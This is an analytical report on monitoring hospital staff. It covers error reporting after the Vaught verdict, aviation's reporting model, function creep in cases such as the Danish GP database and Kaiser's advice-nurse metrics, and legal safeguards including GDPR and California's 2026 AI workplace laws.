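After the verdict, professional bodies predicted that nurses would report fewer errors. AACN, an association of critical-care nurses, said the case would harm "timely and honest reporting". IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a speaker who asked a room of health professionals whether they had reported an error or near miss of their own. About 90% raised their hands. She then asked who would report it today if they might go to prison, and all but five hands went down. This was a show of hands about an extreme threat, so we can't use it to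 predict what the same people would do after an ordinary drug error.

Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital within a few months of the verdict. The nurses thought the publicity might discourage or delay reporting. Some described being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, for minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed without their report. Some also said they would no longer accept a doctor's spoken order, even if waiting for a written one delayed treatment. The researchers recruited through posters and word of mouth, so nurses upset by the case may have been more likely to volunteer.

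The few available accounts of actual reporting, however, describe an increase. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, staff at two US hospital groups, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic, reported more errors in the year after the verdict. Hackensack said that staff had more time to report as Covid-19 declined. It had also linked the reporting system to patients' electronic records and begun to recognise one employee a month for reporting a "good catch". Cleveland Clinic credited its safety strategy and its just culture policy. Given these other changes, reports could have risen even if the verdict made some nurses more reluctant to report errors.

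The case clearly frightened some nurses, but whether they reported fewer errors is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a count of error reports before and after the case that could isolate its effect. In March 2024, Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from criminal liability for unintentional harm, with exceptions such as wilful misconduct. Researchers could compare error reports there and in neighbouring states before and after the law, though many nurses may not know that it exists.

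The case also shows how useful an account of an error can be. Manufacturers changed their cabinets so that an override search can require five letters, although not every hospital has switched this on. The weakness was common, and KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* counted at least seven similar incidents after Vaught's arrest in 2019. *A failure in the medication delivery system* describes how Henry Ford Health, another hospital group, used the Vanderbilt case to improve its own drug safety, and points out that this analysis would have been impossible without disclosure.

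### Just culture when there is a log

Paradiso (2022) argues in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that voluntary reporting depends on staff trusting that nobody will hold their reports against them. The nurses who got into trouble over minor mistakes they had reported themselves would have little reason for that trust, regardless of their hospital's just culture policy.

A log makes the policy harder to follow because it attaches a name to an action before anyone has asked about the circumstances. But the log can also help if the hospital looks at everyone's records before judging one person. If the cabinet log shows that 30 nurses on a unit use the override every day, punishing only the nurse whose patient was harmed would be punishing her for bad luck. The hospital should instead find out why the cabinet is so slow. If one nurse uses the override ten times as often as colleagues with similar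 patients, someone should ask her why, and she may have a good reason.

Vanderbilt could have checked Vaught's figure of 20 overrides in this way. Routine overrides explain why she bypassed the normal search, but not why she failed to read a vial whose cap was labelled as containing a paralysing agent. Supporters of just culture could still disagree about whether that failure was a slip or something worse.

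Investigators also need a limit on what they look up. When a nurse reports a late dose, they could open only the records for that patient and that hour, and show her what they find. They should not search the rest of her shift. This limit addresses the fear that reporting one mistake will expose others, but the hospital will also need written rules on discipline.

The hospital should give staff examples of what the system cannot detect, so that they don't assume it has already reported an event. The hospital could also add a line to the reporting form asking staff to report events even if they think a sensor recorded them. Whoever reads the form should tell the reporter what changed because of the report.

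### What aviation does differently

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. It soon handed the work to NASA, because pilots were more likely to confide in an organisation that could not punish them.

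NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it accounts of hazards and mistakes. Its analysts may phone a reporter for details. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove other identifying information before they share the report. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

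The FAA also encourages reporting by usually waiving the penalty for pilots who break a rule by accident and file a report within ten days, even if it learns of the violation from another source such as radar. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

Aviation rules give a pilot who suspects that radar recorded her mistake a strong reason to report it. A monitored nurse usually has the opposite incentive, because reporting draws attention to a log entry that might otherwise go unread. A hospital could copy the aviation approach by promising not to discipline anyone for an unintentional lapse that they report within, say, three days, even if a sensor also recorded it. Monitoring might then increase reporting. Some of the extra reports would be brief and self-protective, though, so a higher number would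 not prove that staff feel safer.

The aviation scheme is less useful when a patient has been harmed, because its protection from penalties excludes accidents. An exact copy would not have covered Vaught. A hospital also can't make promises on behalf of a prosecutor or a licensing board. Removing names protects staff better in a national scheme than on a single ward, where colleagues may recognise an event from the drug and the date. Hospitals could pool their reports through an outside body, but local managers would still need enough detail to fix a broken dispenser.

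### Measuring reports against harm

A hospital that introduces monitoring should check whether staff keep reporting. The number of reports is not enough, since it should fall if care becomes safer. A better measure divides the number of reports by the number of harmful events that independent reviewers find in patients' records. A hypothetical hospital might have these results for two periods of equal length:

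| | Before monitoring | After monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 40 | 24 |
| Independently reviewed harmful events | 200 | 160 |
| Reports per harmful event | 0.20 | 0.15 |

If staff had continued to file 0.20 reports per event, 160 events would have produced 32 reports. Safer care, in the sense of fewer harmful events, therefore explains only half of the 16-report drop.

Staff could still be exactly as willing to report as before. Suppose they report half of all serious harm but only a tenth of minor harm, and the hospital mostly prevents serious harm:

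| Type of harm | Events before | Reports before | Events after | Reports after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (staff report 50%) | 50 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| Minor (staff report 10%) | 150 | 15 | 140 | 14 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 160 | 24 |

The totals are the same as in the first example, but here the ratio falls because there is less of the harm that staff usually report. The hospital should therefore calculate the ratio separately for serious and minor harm.

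The fall in the ratio could also be due to chance. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 57% to a rise of 30%. The hospital would need about four times as many reports and events before chance became an unlikely explanation for a fall from 0.20 to 0.15, and even more to examine each type of harm. If it introduces the system ward by ward, it can also check whether the ratio fell on wards that don't have the system yet.

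A ratio of 0.15 does not mean that staff reported 15% of the harmful events, because many reports concern near misses and hazards, which reviewers don't count as harm. The study in which only 16 patients overlapped shows how much staff reports and reviewers' findings can differ. Near misses are best counted separately, because hospitals usually want more reports of them.

The reviewers should cover the same wards and periods as the incident reports, use the same method each time and not see the reports. If they used the reports to find harm, a fall in reporting would also lower their count of events and hide part of the problem. If they started using data from the new sensors, they might find more events and make reporting look worse than it was. Reviewing records is also slow. The 2016 review found adverse events in 30% to 35% of hospital admissions, so finding 200 events could mean reading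 about 600 patients' records, which would take 200 hours for each period at 20 minutes per record.

A lower ratio is a reason to check which reports are missing. If staff still report hazards but no longer report events that the sensors can detect, they may assume the system has already reported them. If they report as often as before but more of them leave out their names, fear is a more likely cause. If they have also stopped reporting problems nobody would blame them for, such as a broken hoist, they may be too busy to fill in the form.

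## Keeping safety data from being used for other ends

When staff accept a monitoring system, they accept the uses of its data that the hospital describes at the time, but the hospital may later think of others. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, quoted in The Living Library, an online research digest, defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change". Few people notice the change, and those affected might well have objected. Using hand hygiene badges to time lunch breaks would be function creep, while making the badges more accurate would only improve the existing system.

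An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep, in which a system takes on new functions, is a core feature of algorithmic systems rather than an exception, so people should expect repurposing wherever someone holds data. This gives a hospital good reason to ask what its data could reveal, as well as what its current managers intend to do with them.

### How data come to serve other uses

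Sometimes one person finds a new purpose for existing equipment. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated a railway that used cameras to monitor train movements, a use that both the company and the union considered necessary. The manager responsible for the cameras saw two employees getting into their car, so he went to his office and zoomed in to see whether they were leaving the site. The company disciplined them for leaving work without permission.

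Data can also reach new recipients, which Aaen and Nielsen (2018), in *The Dark Side of Successful Data Intensive Projects*, call "stakeholder creep". For example, an infection prevention team might start copying its hand hygiene reports to the human resources department. That department would bring different questions to the same reports and have different powers to act on them.

Storing safety data longer gives people more time to find other uses for it. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario dealt with a hospital whose video was accessible for only 30 days unless someone extracted it for a designated purpose. HR Insider's *Watching out for privacy limitations on employer video surveillance* describes a dispute outside healthcare over vehicle cameras whose AI software generated alerts about speeding, phone use and other risks. The system eventually overwrote ordinary recordings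 but kept the video and location data from each alert indefinitely, and the company reviewed the alerts to decide whether drivers needed coaching or discipline. With a system like this, someone reviewing an old alert may not have the recordings of ordinary work that could put an apparent lapse in context.

Linking records can reveal things that neither shows alone, as when someone compares a disguised recording of an operation with the staff rota.

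Staff find it especially hard to notice when monitoring shifts from group to individual data, because the equipment and the published figures can stay the same. The intensive care unit with cameras on its sinks had promised to use them only for group results, but a specialist who worked on the study said he had looked up individuals.

### A test for function creep

To judge whether function creep has occurred, a hospital or union should establish:

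1. what purpose the employer stated before it collected the data
2. what anyone later used the data for
3. who decided on the later use
4. whether staff knew about it before it began
5. how strong the evidence is.

The best evidence that safety data has been misused is a finding by a court or regulator, or peer-reviewed research. Internal documents and consistent accounts from several people are weaker but still useful. Surveys in which staff say they fear later misuse can help a hospital gauge trust, but they don't show that misuse has occurred.

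An employer can monitor staff harshly without function creep. If it bought a system to make people work faster and uses it for that, the purpose hasn't changed. Staff may have good reasons to object, but holding the employer to its original purpose won't help them.

### The Danish general practice database

The best-documented healthcare case involves Danish general practitioners (GPs), who work outside hospitals. Wadmann and Hoeyer (2018), in *Dangers of the digital fit*, reconstructed it from public documents and interviews with 15 people. Around 2005, a few GPs developed a database to help their colleagues improve care. Software copied data from patients' records and showed each GP information such as which patients with diabetes had missed their annual check-up and how the GP's results compared with national averages. Even a GP who later led the opposition said the system had given doctors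 "a fantastic overview".

Other people then saw uses for the data.

| From | Added purpose |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Research, quality monitoring by health authorities, online access for patients |
| 2012 | Management information, audit and planning for health authorities |
| 2013 | National economic growth |

Officials wanted some of these uses but did not achieve them. One regional official phoned a developer of the database to ask which diagnoses GPs had recorded for patients who received talking therapy, because he wanted to check whether GPs were claiming the fee for anything else. The unit that ran the database refused such requests, and interviewees said the authorities never carried out this kind of analysis.

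The requests still damaged trust. Some GPs investigated where their data went and found that the software gave the unit access to data far beyond the projects they had signed up for. Two of them reported the unit and a regional government to the police, and they and about 70 colleagues uninstalled the software. About 20,000 patients asked to opt out. In autumn 2014 the authorities suspended the data collection after concluding that it was probably illegal. GPs and the regions took another three years to agree on a narrower arrangement.

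The case meets most of the test. The original purpose was to give GPs feedback, but regional authorities and politicians later pursued other purposes. It is less clear whether the GPs knew. The developers pointed out that GPs had let a technician install the software and received a fee for it, and that the GPs' organisation had agreed to some of the changes. But individual GPs could easily miss the changes because the software ran in the background and gave them no extra work. Their earlier consent is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the later uses.

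*The dark side of data ecosystems* (Aaen, Nielsen and Carugati, 2022) studied the same project over 15 years and also concluded that reusing data can undermine a project's legitimacy. This lesson applies only partly to hospitals. Most of the Danish data concerned patients, and self-employed GPs could uninstall the software. A nurse who objects to a ceiling sensor can't remove it, so she may express her distrust by staying silent or resigning.

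### Kaiser Permanente's advice nurses

Kaiser Permanente's advice nurses assess patients' symptoms by phone and tell them what to do next. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticise nurses or summon them to performance meetings for spending more than 15 minutes on a call. They said call time also counts towards nurses' monthly scores.

Many calls are hard to finish in that time. Nurses said that calls through an interpreter often take 30 minutes or more. Some said they were told to follow a script and give no more than two or three pieces of advice. One recalled losing marks for repeating advice to a patient whose unusual symptoms made the nurse worry about a heart problem. Nurses also said they used to get around ten minutes after a call to write their notes or collect themselves, but now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy.

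Nurses said that Kaiser began testing an AI tool in summer 2024 that rated the empathy and tone of voice of nurses and patients. One nurse said the AI "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses signed a petition for patient privacy, more transparency and the right to use their professional judgement. The test ended in November 2024, though union representatives heard that managers might bring the tool back. KFF Health News' *Call Centers Replaced Many Doctors’ Receptionists* mentions a union flyer that claimed protests had delayed an AI tool for measuring "active listening". This may be the same tool, but nobody has shown that the petition ended the test.

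Kaiser denies the central complaint. It told The Markup that it does not judge performance by average handle time or hold staff to targets for call length. Average handle time is the average length of a call, often including the work that follows it. Kaiser says the tools support quality assurance and that its performance evaluations improve patient outcomes. It would not answer questions about the empathy tool, including whether patients knew about it.

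#### What the monitoring changed

The clearest example of an effect on care is the nurse who held back from comforting a woman newly diagnosed with terminal cancer. The nurse first feared that the woman was suicidal, then realised that the woman was in shock and needed someone to talk to. But the nurse wondered whether she would face discipline "for going off script or saying more than what is necessary". She also stopped using humour with patients because she knew Kaiser was recording the calls.

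Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, stayed on the phone for more than an hour with a suicidal man until the police reached him, even though she expected it to raise her average call time for weeks.

How much one long call raises a nurse's average depends on the period the employer uses. Suppose a nurse takes 25 calls a day, each lasting 14 minutes. If one lasts 70 minutes instead, her average for that day rises to just over 16 minutes, but her average over 20 working days rises by only seven seconds. If Kaiser does score call time, it could reduce some of the fear by showing nurses this calculation or by leaving emergencies out of the average. Neither step would help a nurse whose manager questions her about a single long call. Sanchez said she had accompanied colleagues to meetings where managers found nothing wrong with a call except its length, but she had not seen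 anyone fired for it.

Nobody knows whether the pressure has harmed patients. The nurses lose contact with callers once the call ends. A 2024 records request to a California regulator found no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times, but callers would have no reason to complain about advice they never knew they had missed.

#### Function creep or productivity monitoring

The nurses' account fits productivity monitoring from the start better than it fits function creep. *National Nurse magazine January-February 2018* (2018), published by the union National Nurses United, describes a memo headed as a verbal warning in which a Kaiser manager criticised an advice nurse's average call time and calls per hour. The magazine also quotes a scoring key for empathy, under which "Good luck" did not count as empathetic. If these documents are genuine, Kaiser was managing call times and scoring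 empathy at least six years before it tested the AI tool. The tool automated the scoring and potentially allowed Kaiser to score more calls.

A Kaiser call centre for pharmacy customers shows how large that second change can be. NICE's *Kaiser Permanente Brightens the Pharmacy Experience for Customers and Staff* (2024), published by the software's vendor, says reviewers used to assess two calls per agent each month. The AI now scores every call for empathy, active listening and other skills. The centre aims for an average handle time of 240 seconds, and agents can see their own average talk time.

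This shows that part of the company treats shorter calls as a management goal while describing the same system as a way to improve service. It doesn't disprove Kaiser's denial, because this is a different workforce and a goal for a whole call centre need not affect anyone's appraisal. NiCE's *Case Study*, another account from the vendor, quotes a Kaiser manager who wanted agents to see the software as a tool "to help them, not to penalize them". He said union representatives had joined the pilot. The centre also uses the call data in its work with other departments, so data can reach new recipients even when a union is involved in the system.

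Call length matters for safety. ClearTriage's *Clinical Newsletter for Telehealth Triage Nurses* (2026) says that employers routinely monitor it and that longer calls make other patients wait longer. One of those patients may have chest pain. A call centre could use call lengths to decide how many nurses it needs without scoring individual nurses.

The evidence is credible but incomplete. Several nurses agree, three of them have attended performance meetings as union representatives, and the accounts resemble those from 2018. But the nurse who spoke to KFF Health News described an unwritten limit of 12 minutes, not 15, which might reflect a different site or an informal rule. Some of the nurses were also anonymous, the union was about to negotiate a contract, and nobody has published the formula for the monthly score. Kaiser's denial is wrong if that formula includes call time, but even if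 it doesn't, managers have left experienced nurses believing that it does.

If Kaiser told nurses that it recorded calls only to check clinical advice and then used the recordings to rate their tone, that would be function creep. The available accounts don't establish what Kaiser originally told the nurses.

### Badges, logs, drug records and cameras

Documented cases of other kinds are rarer than staff complaints would suggest.

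| Data | Stated purpose | Later use | Who decided | Did staff know? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location badges | Finding staff and equipment | Discipline, which nurses feared | No decision documented | About the badges, yes | Weak: complaints and descriptions of products |
| Record-access logs | Detecting improper access to records | Research on how clinicians work | Researchers | Unclear | Strong for research, absent for scoring individuals |
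| Drug, patient and time-clock records | Care, stock control and recording hours | Rating transactions for risk of theft | Hospitals and a software company | Unclear | Strong: peer-reviewed, with authors from the company |
| Covert operating room cameras | Catching a drug thief | Accusing a doctor of theft | The hospital | No | Moderate: hospital statements and court proceedings |
| Waiting room video | Not documented, probably security | Investigating a nurse after a death | The hospital | Unclear | Moderate: the hospital's account |

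#### Location badges

Tracking technology makes misuse easy. Labor Notes' *Tracking Devices Anger Nurses*, from the union press, says supervisors using one such system could get a printout of where any of their staff had been. East Bay Express' *Big Mother Is Watching Them* reports that nurses worried managers would use badges to second-guess them in job evaluations or discipline.

Neither account documents a hospital using badge data collected for safety to punish someone. Such cases may exist in confidential personnel files, but a union that cites these articles as proof of misuse will lose the argument. It could instead ask whether the system can print a record of an individual's movements. The hospital can hardly deny that it can if the vendor advertises the feature.

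A hospital can also be open about using badges to manage staff, which isn't function creep even if nurses dislike it. Florida Hospital Celebration Health introduced badges in 2011 to send nurses where and when it needed them, according to RTInsights' *Real-Time Nursing*.

#### Record-access logs

Electronic patient record systems log who opened each record and when. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that organisations historically used these logs to investigate security breaches. Certified US systems must keep these logs, so a hospital can't avoid the risk of reuse by not collecting the data.

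Researchers now also use the logs to measure work. According to *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of this research, investigators increasingly rely on them because direct observation is slow and surveys are prone to bias. *Characterization of Electronic Health Record Use Outside Scheduled Clinic Hours*, a study approved by ethics boards, used a month of logs from a US children's hospital to examine how much primary care paediatricians worked on records outside clinic hours.

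This new purpose could benefit the doctors by showing work that doesn't appear in their schedules, but the same figures could also make a careful doctor look slow. There seems to be no well-documented case of a hospital using these logs to judge an individual's productivity, so for now this is a risk to guard against.

Discipline based on a log isn't function creep when the log is used for its intended purpose. Mondaq's *Arbitrator upholds termination of nurse for patient privacy breaches* describes one such case, in which an Ontario nurse opened more than 500 patients' records in a year without a professional reason. After a patient complained, her hospital found this in an audit of the log and dismissed her.

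#### Drug-theft software

Software that looks for drug theft depends on linking records. Knight, May and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting drug diversion in health-system data using machine learning and advanced analytics*, combined data from ten US hospitals, including patients' charts and records of drug cabinets, pharmacy stock and purchases. Some hospitals also supplied time-clock data, which could show whether someone had taken out drugs while off duty. A hospital can therefore use records of a nurse's working hours as evidence in a theft investigation.

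The model gave each movement of a drug a risk score. Possible warning signs included giving a drug late, discarding a full dose and giving drugs in the wrong order. These can indicate theft or a bad shift. A ward manager who saw the scores could easily start using them to measure performance.

Knight and colleagues report 96.3% accuracy, but this measures how well the model reproduced their own rule, which labelled roughly the riskiest 2% of transactions, not how well it identified thieves. They then ran it on past data that included 22 nurses known to have stolen drugs, and it flagged all of them earlier than the hospitals had, by a median of 74 days.

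The value of that result depends on how many honest staff the software also flagged. The data covered 27.9 million transactions by 20,796 clinicians, or about 1,340 each. If the software flagged 2% of transactions, the average clinician would have about 27 alerts, so an early alert for a thief would mean little by itself. Two of the six authors worked for the company that sold the software.

The software can also miss theft. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a nurse anaesthetist in Chattanooga who admitted taking leftover fentanyl for months. In June 2025, his colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. According to the state nursing board, the hospital's audit afterwards found about five occasions when the software had not flagged missing drugs. The hospital was using a later version of the software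 Knight and colleagues had tested.

Using linked records to protect patients from drug theft is defensible if staff know about it, but using the resulting scores in appraisals would be function creep. Staff may fear this even when a hospital tells them about the software. Speak Out Now's *Artificial Intelligence Monitoring Workers at AHS* (2025), a partisan newsletter, quotes a training slide saying that software at Alameda Health System in California compares clinicians with "a dynamically selected peer group". It asks whether a nurse would look suspicious after several shifts with a patient who needed unusually high doses of opioids. The question is not evidence that this happened, but the hospital should be able to answer it.

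#### Covert cameras

In July 2012, Sharp Grossmont Hospital in California began hiding motion-activated cameras in computer monitors in three operating rooms at its women's centre, where drugs had gone missing from the anaesthesia carts. The cameras ran for nearly a year. *Video Surveillance Captures Anesthesiologist Removing Drug Vials*, from AORN, an association of operating room nurses, says the cameras recorded an anaesthesiologist putting vials in his pocket a dozen times. They also recorded women having caesareans and other operations.

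The hospital installed the cameras to catch a thief and used them to accuse one, so this wasn't function creep. Even with that narrow purpose, the cameras might have recorded about 1,800 patients, according to a lawsuit reported by Advisory Board (2019). By the time of that report, a judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, but had also refused the hospital's request to decide it without a trial. The lawsuit also claimed that the hospital kept no record of who watched the videos or why, according to *Lawsuit alleges California hospital secretly recorded 1,800 patients* (Becker's Hospital Review).

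AORN's *San Diego Hospital Sued Over Secret Videos of Exposed Female Patients* reports that the hospital's case against the accused doctor relied on 12 videos, while his lawyer demanded nearly 7,000 clips that he said would clear his client. The lawyer said doctors at the hospital commonly removed drugs from the carts, and the doctor said other footage would show him using or returning the drugs. The hospital didn't want to release the additional footage because it showed exposed patients. AORN's *Doc No Longer Facing Drug-Theft Charges* later reported that he no longer faced theft charges.

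Patient privacy was a good reason to restrict the videos, but the restriction made it hard for the doctor to use them in his defence, while the hospital could still use them against him. A hospital shouldn't rely on selected clips if it can't show the accused person the surrounding footage.

### When reuse is justified

An absolute ban on using safety data for other purposes would protect some people who do not deserve protection. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse fired after man dies in Cayuga Medical Center ED waiting room* describes a patient who died after waiting two hours in a New York State emergency department. The nurse had recorded his vital signs, but the hospital said its video showed that she had not approached him during those two hours and was at a desk when she entered them. The hospital dismissed her after reviewing the video and interviewing staff.

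If the hospital's account is right, refusing to look at the video would have been wrong. The patient could no longer describe what had happened, and other patients would have continued to depend on a nurse who invented measurements. A just culture protects staff who make honest mistakes, but not those who falsify records. The video could also have cleared her, for instance by showing that she had examined him and typed the results later.

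Drug theft supports the same argument. Investigators have linked it to more than 200 infections since 1985, mostly with hepatitis C, according to US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention figures cited by CBS News. Someone who takes part of a dose can contaminate the rest and infect the patient who receives it. A hospital owes it to those patients to use any data it has that could identify the source.

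But almost any lapse can be described as a threat to patients. A manager could call a missed hand cleaning potential harm and use that to justify searching a month of someone's movements. An exception for serious harm therefore needs to limit how much data can be searched, as well as the purpose of the search. In the Cayuga case, the hospital had a death, a known patient and a two-hour period to examine. Searching every nurse's video for false records, without any sign that something was wrong, would have been a new monitoring programme.

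The same reasoning separates useful research from surveillance. About 80 projects used anonymised data from the Danish database, and few doctors would object to a study that shows which patients miss out on care. Researchers usually don't need to know which nurse or doctor made an entry. If a hospital wants to keep staff names in old badge data that it says is for research, it should explain why.

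Staff may still report less or speak less freely once they know that exceptions exist. The hospital can't prevent this entirely, but it can limit the number of exceptions. It should define deliberate harm in advance, with examples, and require someone outside the ward's management to approve each search. Before making any decision about a person under investigation, the hospital should tell her what it looked at.

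### Limits on the data

Written rules and contract terms matter, but they are easier to overlook than limits on what the system records. If a ward needs only a group hand hygiene rate, the hospital can ask the vendor not to record badge numbers at all. A later manager who changes the policy still won't be able to recover badge numbers from before the change.

When the hospital needs individual data, for example to give wearers private feedback, a gatekeeper like the one suggested for surgical recordings could hold the list that links badges to names. The hospital should test this arrangement by asking a colleague to try to identify a few volunteers from the data the infection prevention team can see.

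Deletion dates should apply to alerts, exported spreadsheets and the vendor's copies as well as the original recordings. When someone extracts a record for an investigation, the hospital should also save what came before and after it, plus comparable records from colleagues where relevant. Otherwise, evidence that could clear a nurse may be deleted after 30 days even though the hospital keeps the clip used against her.

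The hospital should also log each time someone looks up an individual, along with the reason, and let staff see the entries about themselves. If the railway company had required this, its manager would have had to write down why he was using a train camera to check whether two employees were leaving the site.

New uses of the data should require an announcement even when they create no work for staff. The Danish GPs might have objected in 2010, while compromise was still possible, if each added purpose had appeared on their screens. A hospital could send staff one page listing the data's current uses and recipients, with any changes marked, a month before those changes take effect.

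The hospital also has to check that the page it gave to staff is accurate. Twice a year, it can ask the vendor for a list of every user account, scheduled report and data export, and compare that list with the page. An unexpected account may belong to a manager who left years ago, or it may show that another department has been receiving individual results.

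## Setting the rules before switching on

A hospital can change its own policy at any time, so staff are better protected by laws, signed agreements and equipment that never collects the data. Legal protection varies greatly between countries, and several of the newest rules have not yet taken effect.

No trials seem to have compared hospitals that adopted a safeguard for staff with hospitals that did not. Researchers have tested a few safeguards in other ways, mostly by asking people outside healthcare how they felt about monitoring. The other safeguards are supported only by reasoning.

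| Safeguard | Closest test | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose and discipline | Experiments with imaginary jobs | Whether people expect to accept monitoring |
| Collecting less | Pooled studies of less invasive monitoring | Effect on attitudes |
| Keeping results from managers | None (aviation reporting is a parallel) | |
| Notice and explanation | Pooled studies of more transparent monitoring | Effect on attitudes and perceived fairness |
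| Consultation and agreement | Pooled studies of staff control over monitoring | Effect on attitudes and perceived fairness |
| Audits and penalties | None | |
| End dates and stop conditions | None | |

### Limits on purpose and discipline

An agreement should state the system's purpose and rule out using its data to appraise or discipline staff, with at most a narrow exception for suspected deliberate harm.

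In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to specify a purpose when they collect personal data and restricts later uses that are incompatible with it. The UK has kept a similar rule. But an employer that breaks the rule can sometimes still use the data as evidence. In 2023, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the dismissal of a foundry worker accused of leaving before a shift and claiming pay for it. The employer relied on footage from a visible camera at the gate. The court held that an employer could generally use such a recording to prove deliberate misconduct even if the recording had broken data protection law, and that an agreement with staff representatives could not keep the evidence out of court.

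A promise not to look at recordings may therefore fail when it matters most. Deleting them early is safer.

European law also allows some covert monitoring. In 2019, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a Spanish supermarket's use of hidden cameras. The manager had good reason to suspect serious theft, and the cameras covered only the checkout area and ran for ten days. The hidden cameras in Sharp Grossmont's operating rooms ran for nearly a year. A hospital could reasonably adopt similar limits, using hidden cameras only when it already has evidence of wrongdoing, and only in a small area for a fixed number of days.

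The GDPR generally gives people the right not to have a machine alone make decisions that seriously affect them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. Having a manager sign every warning the software suggests may therefore not be enough to comply. The UK relaxed its version of the rule in 2025, but employers must still let people contest such decisions and get a human to intervene.

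#### California's new laws

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed or vetoed several bills on AI at work on 30 September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that he signed seven of the nine bills on the unions' list. The two he vetoed would have protected health workers.

| Bill | Outcome | What it means for monitored clinical staff |
|---|---|---|
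| SB 947 | Signed, applies from 1 July 2027 | Limits discipline and dismissal based on automated results |
| AB 1883 | Signed | Bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems |
| AB 1331 | Signed | Bans surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1979 | Signed | Protects clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care |
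| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Would have banned retaliation against clinicians for overriding AI, or for relying on it |

AB 1883 doesn't specify a start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws.

SB 947 matters most for discipline. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the result. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

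The corroboration can be weak because the law lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the result. If a nurse's usual dispenser has no sensor, the system will wrongly record missed hand cleaning, and the reviewer can confirm each error from the badge log without breaking the law. A hospital agreement should require evidence from outside the system, such as a visit to the room.

Much also depends on the word "primarily". A manager could say that a nurse's badge score was only one of several reasons for a warning, and the employer would then not need to corroborate the score. This is harder in legal proceedings, because once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

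The law covers systems that produce a simplified result, such as a score, classification or recommendation. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by a firm that advises employers, points out that the law is not limited to products sold as AI. A nurse's monthly compliance score would probably count, but a printout of when she entered each room might not, because the law excludes databases and other compilations of data.

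Monitoring can also harm staff without leading to formal discipline. A nurse with a low score might miss out on a good shift or a promotion, and the rules on corroboration do not clearly apply to either. The University of California, which runs several large hospitals, is covered only if its regents agree.

#### Disagreeing with the software

AI systems that advise clinicians can become staff monitoring systems if the employer records who ignores the advice. Pa Vue, a Kaiser nurse and union representative, told The Markup that she had seen nurses receive lower performance scores for going against software recommendations. In a 2024 National Nurses United survey cited by The Markup, two-thirds of respondents said their own assessment had at some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. The union ran the survey, so the figure may not represent nurses in general, but such disagreements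 are not rare.

The new law on clinical judgement requires hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs their care of a patient (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). A nurse could argue that a hospital breaks this rule if it marks her down for disagreeing with the software, but the law does not mention retaliation.

AB 2575 would have filled that gap. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), employers could not have retaliated against a clinician "based solely on" her overriding or relying on the output of a clinical AI system. She would still have had to meet professional standards and follow the hospital's written policies, except any that simply told her to defer to the AI. The bill would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI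 broke the chain of responsibility.

The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to state senators, argues that AI only assists trained clinicians and does not make decisions about care. That makes the bill's ban on punishing staff for overriding AI sound unnecessary, but it also suggests that the ban would have placed little burden on hospitals. National Nurses United said in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. This overstates the veto's effect, since AB 1979 and other employment laws still apply. A hospital that agrees with the association about AI's role could put AB 2575's ban on retaliation into its own staff agreement.

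### Collecting less

A ward that wants only a group hand hygiene rate can use depth cameras without sound, keep totals and delete the images within minutes.

The GDPR limits employers to the personal data they need for their purpose, and regulators have enforced similar rules in workplaces. In February 2024, the UK's Information Commissioner ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record attendance. The company had collected biometric data from more than 2,000 staff at 38 leisure centres without showing why ID cards or fobs would not work. A hospital that uses facial recognition to calculate a ward average would likewise have to show why a less intrusive method would not work.

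Collecting less data may also reduce a hospital's duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Its rules for such systems, now due to apply from 2 December 2027, include oversight by trained people. A system that produces only ward totals may fall outside this category because it does not evaluate individuals, but a hospital would need legal advice to be sure.

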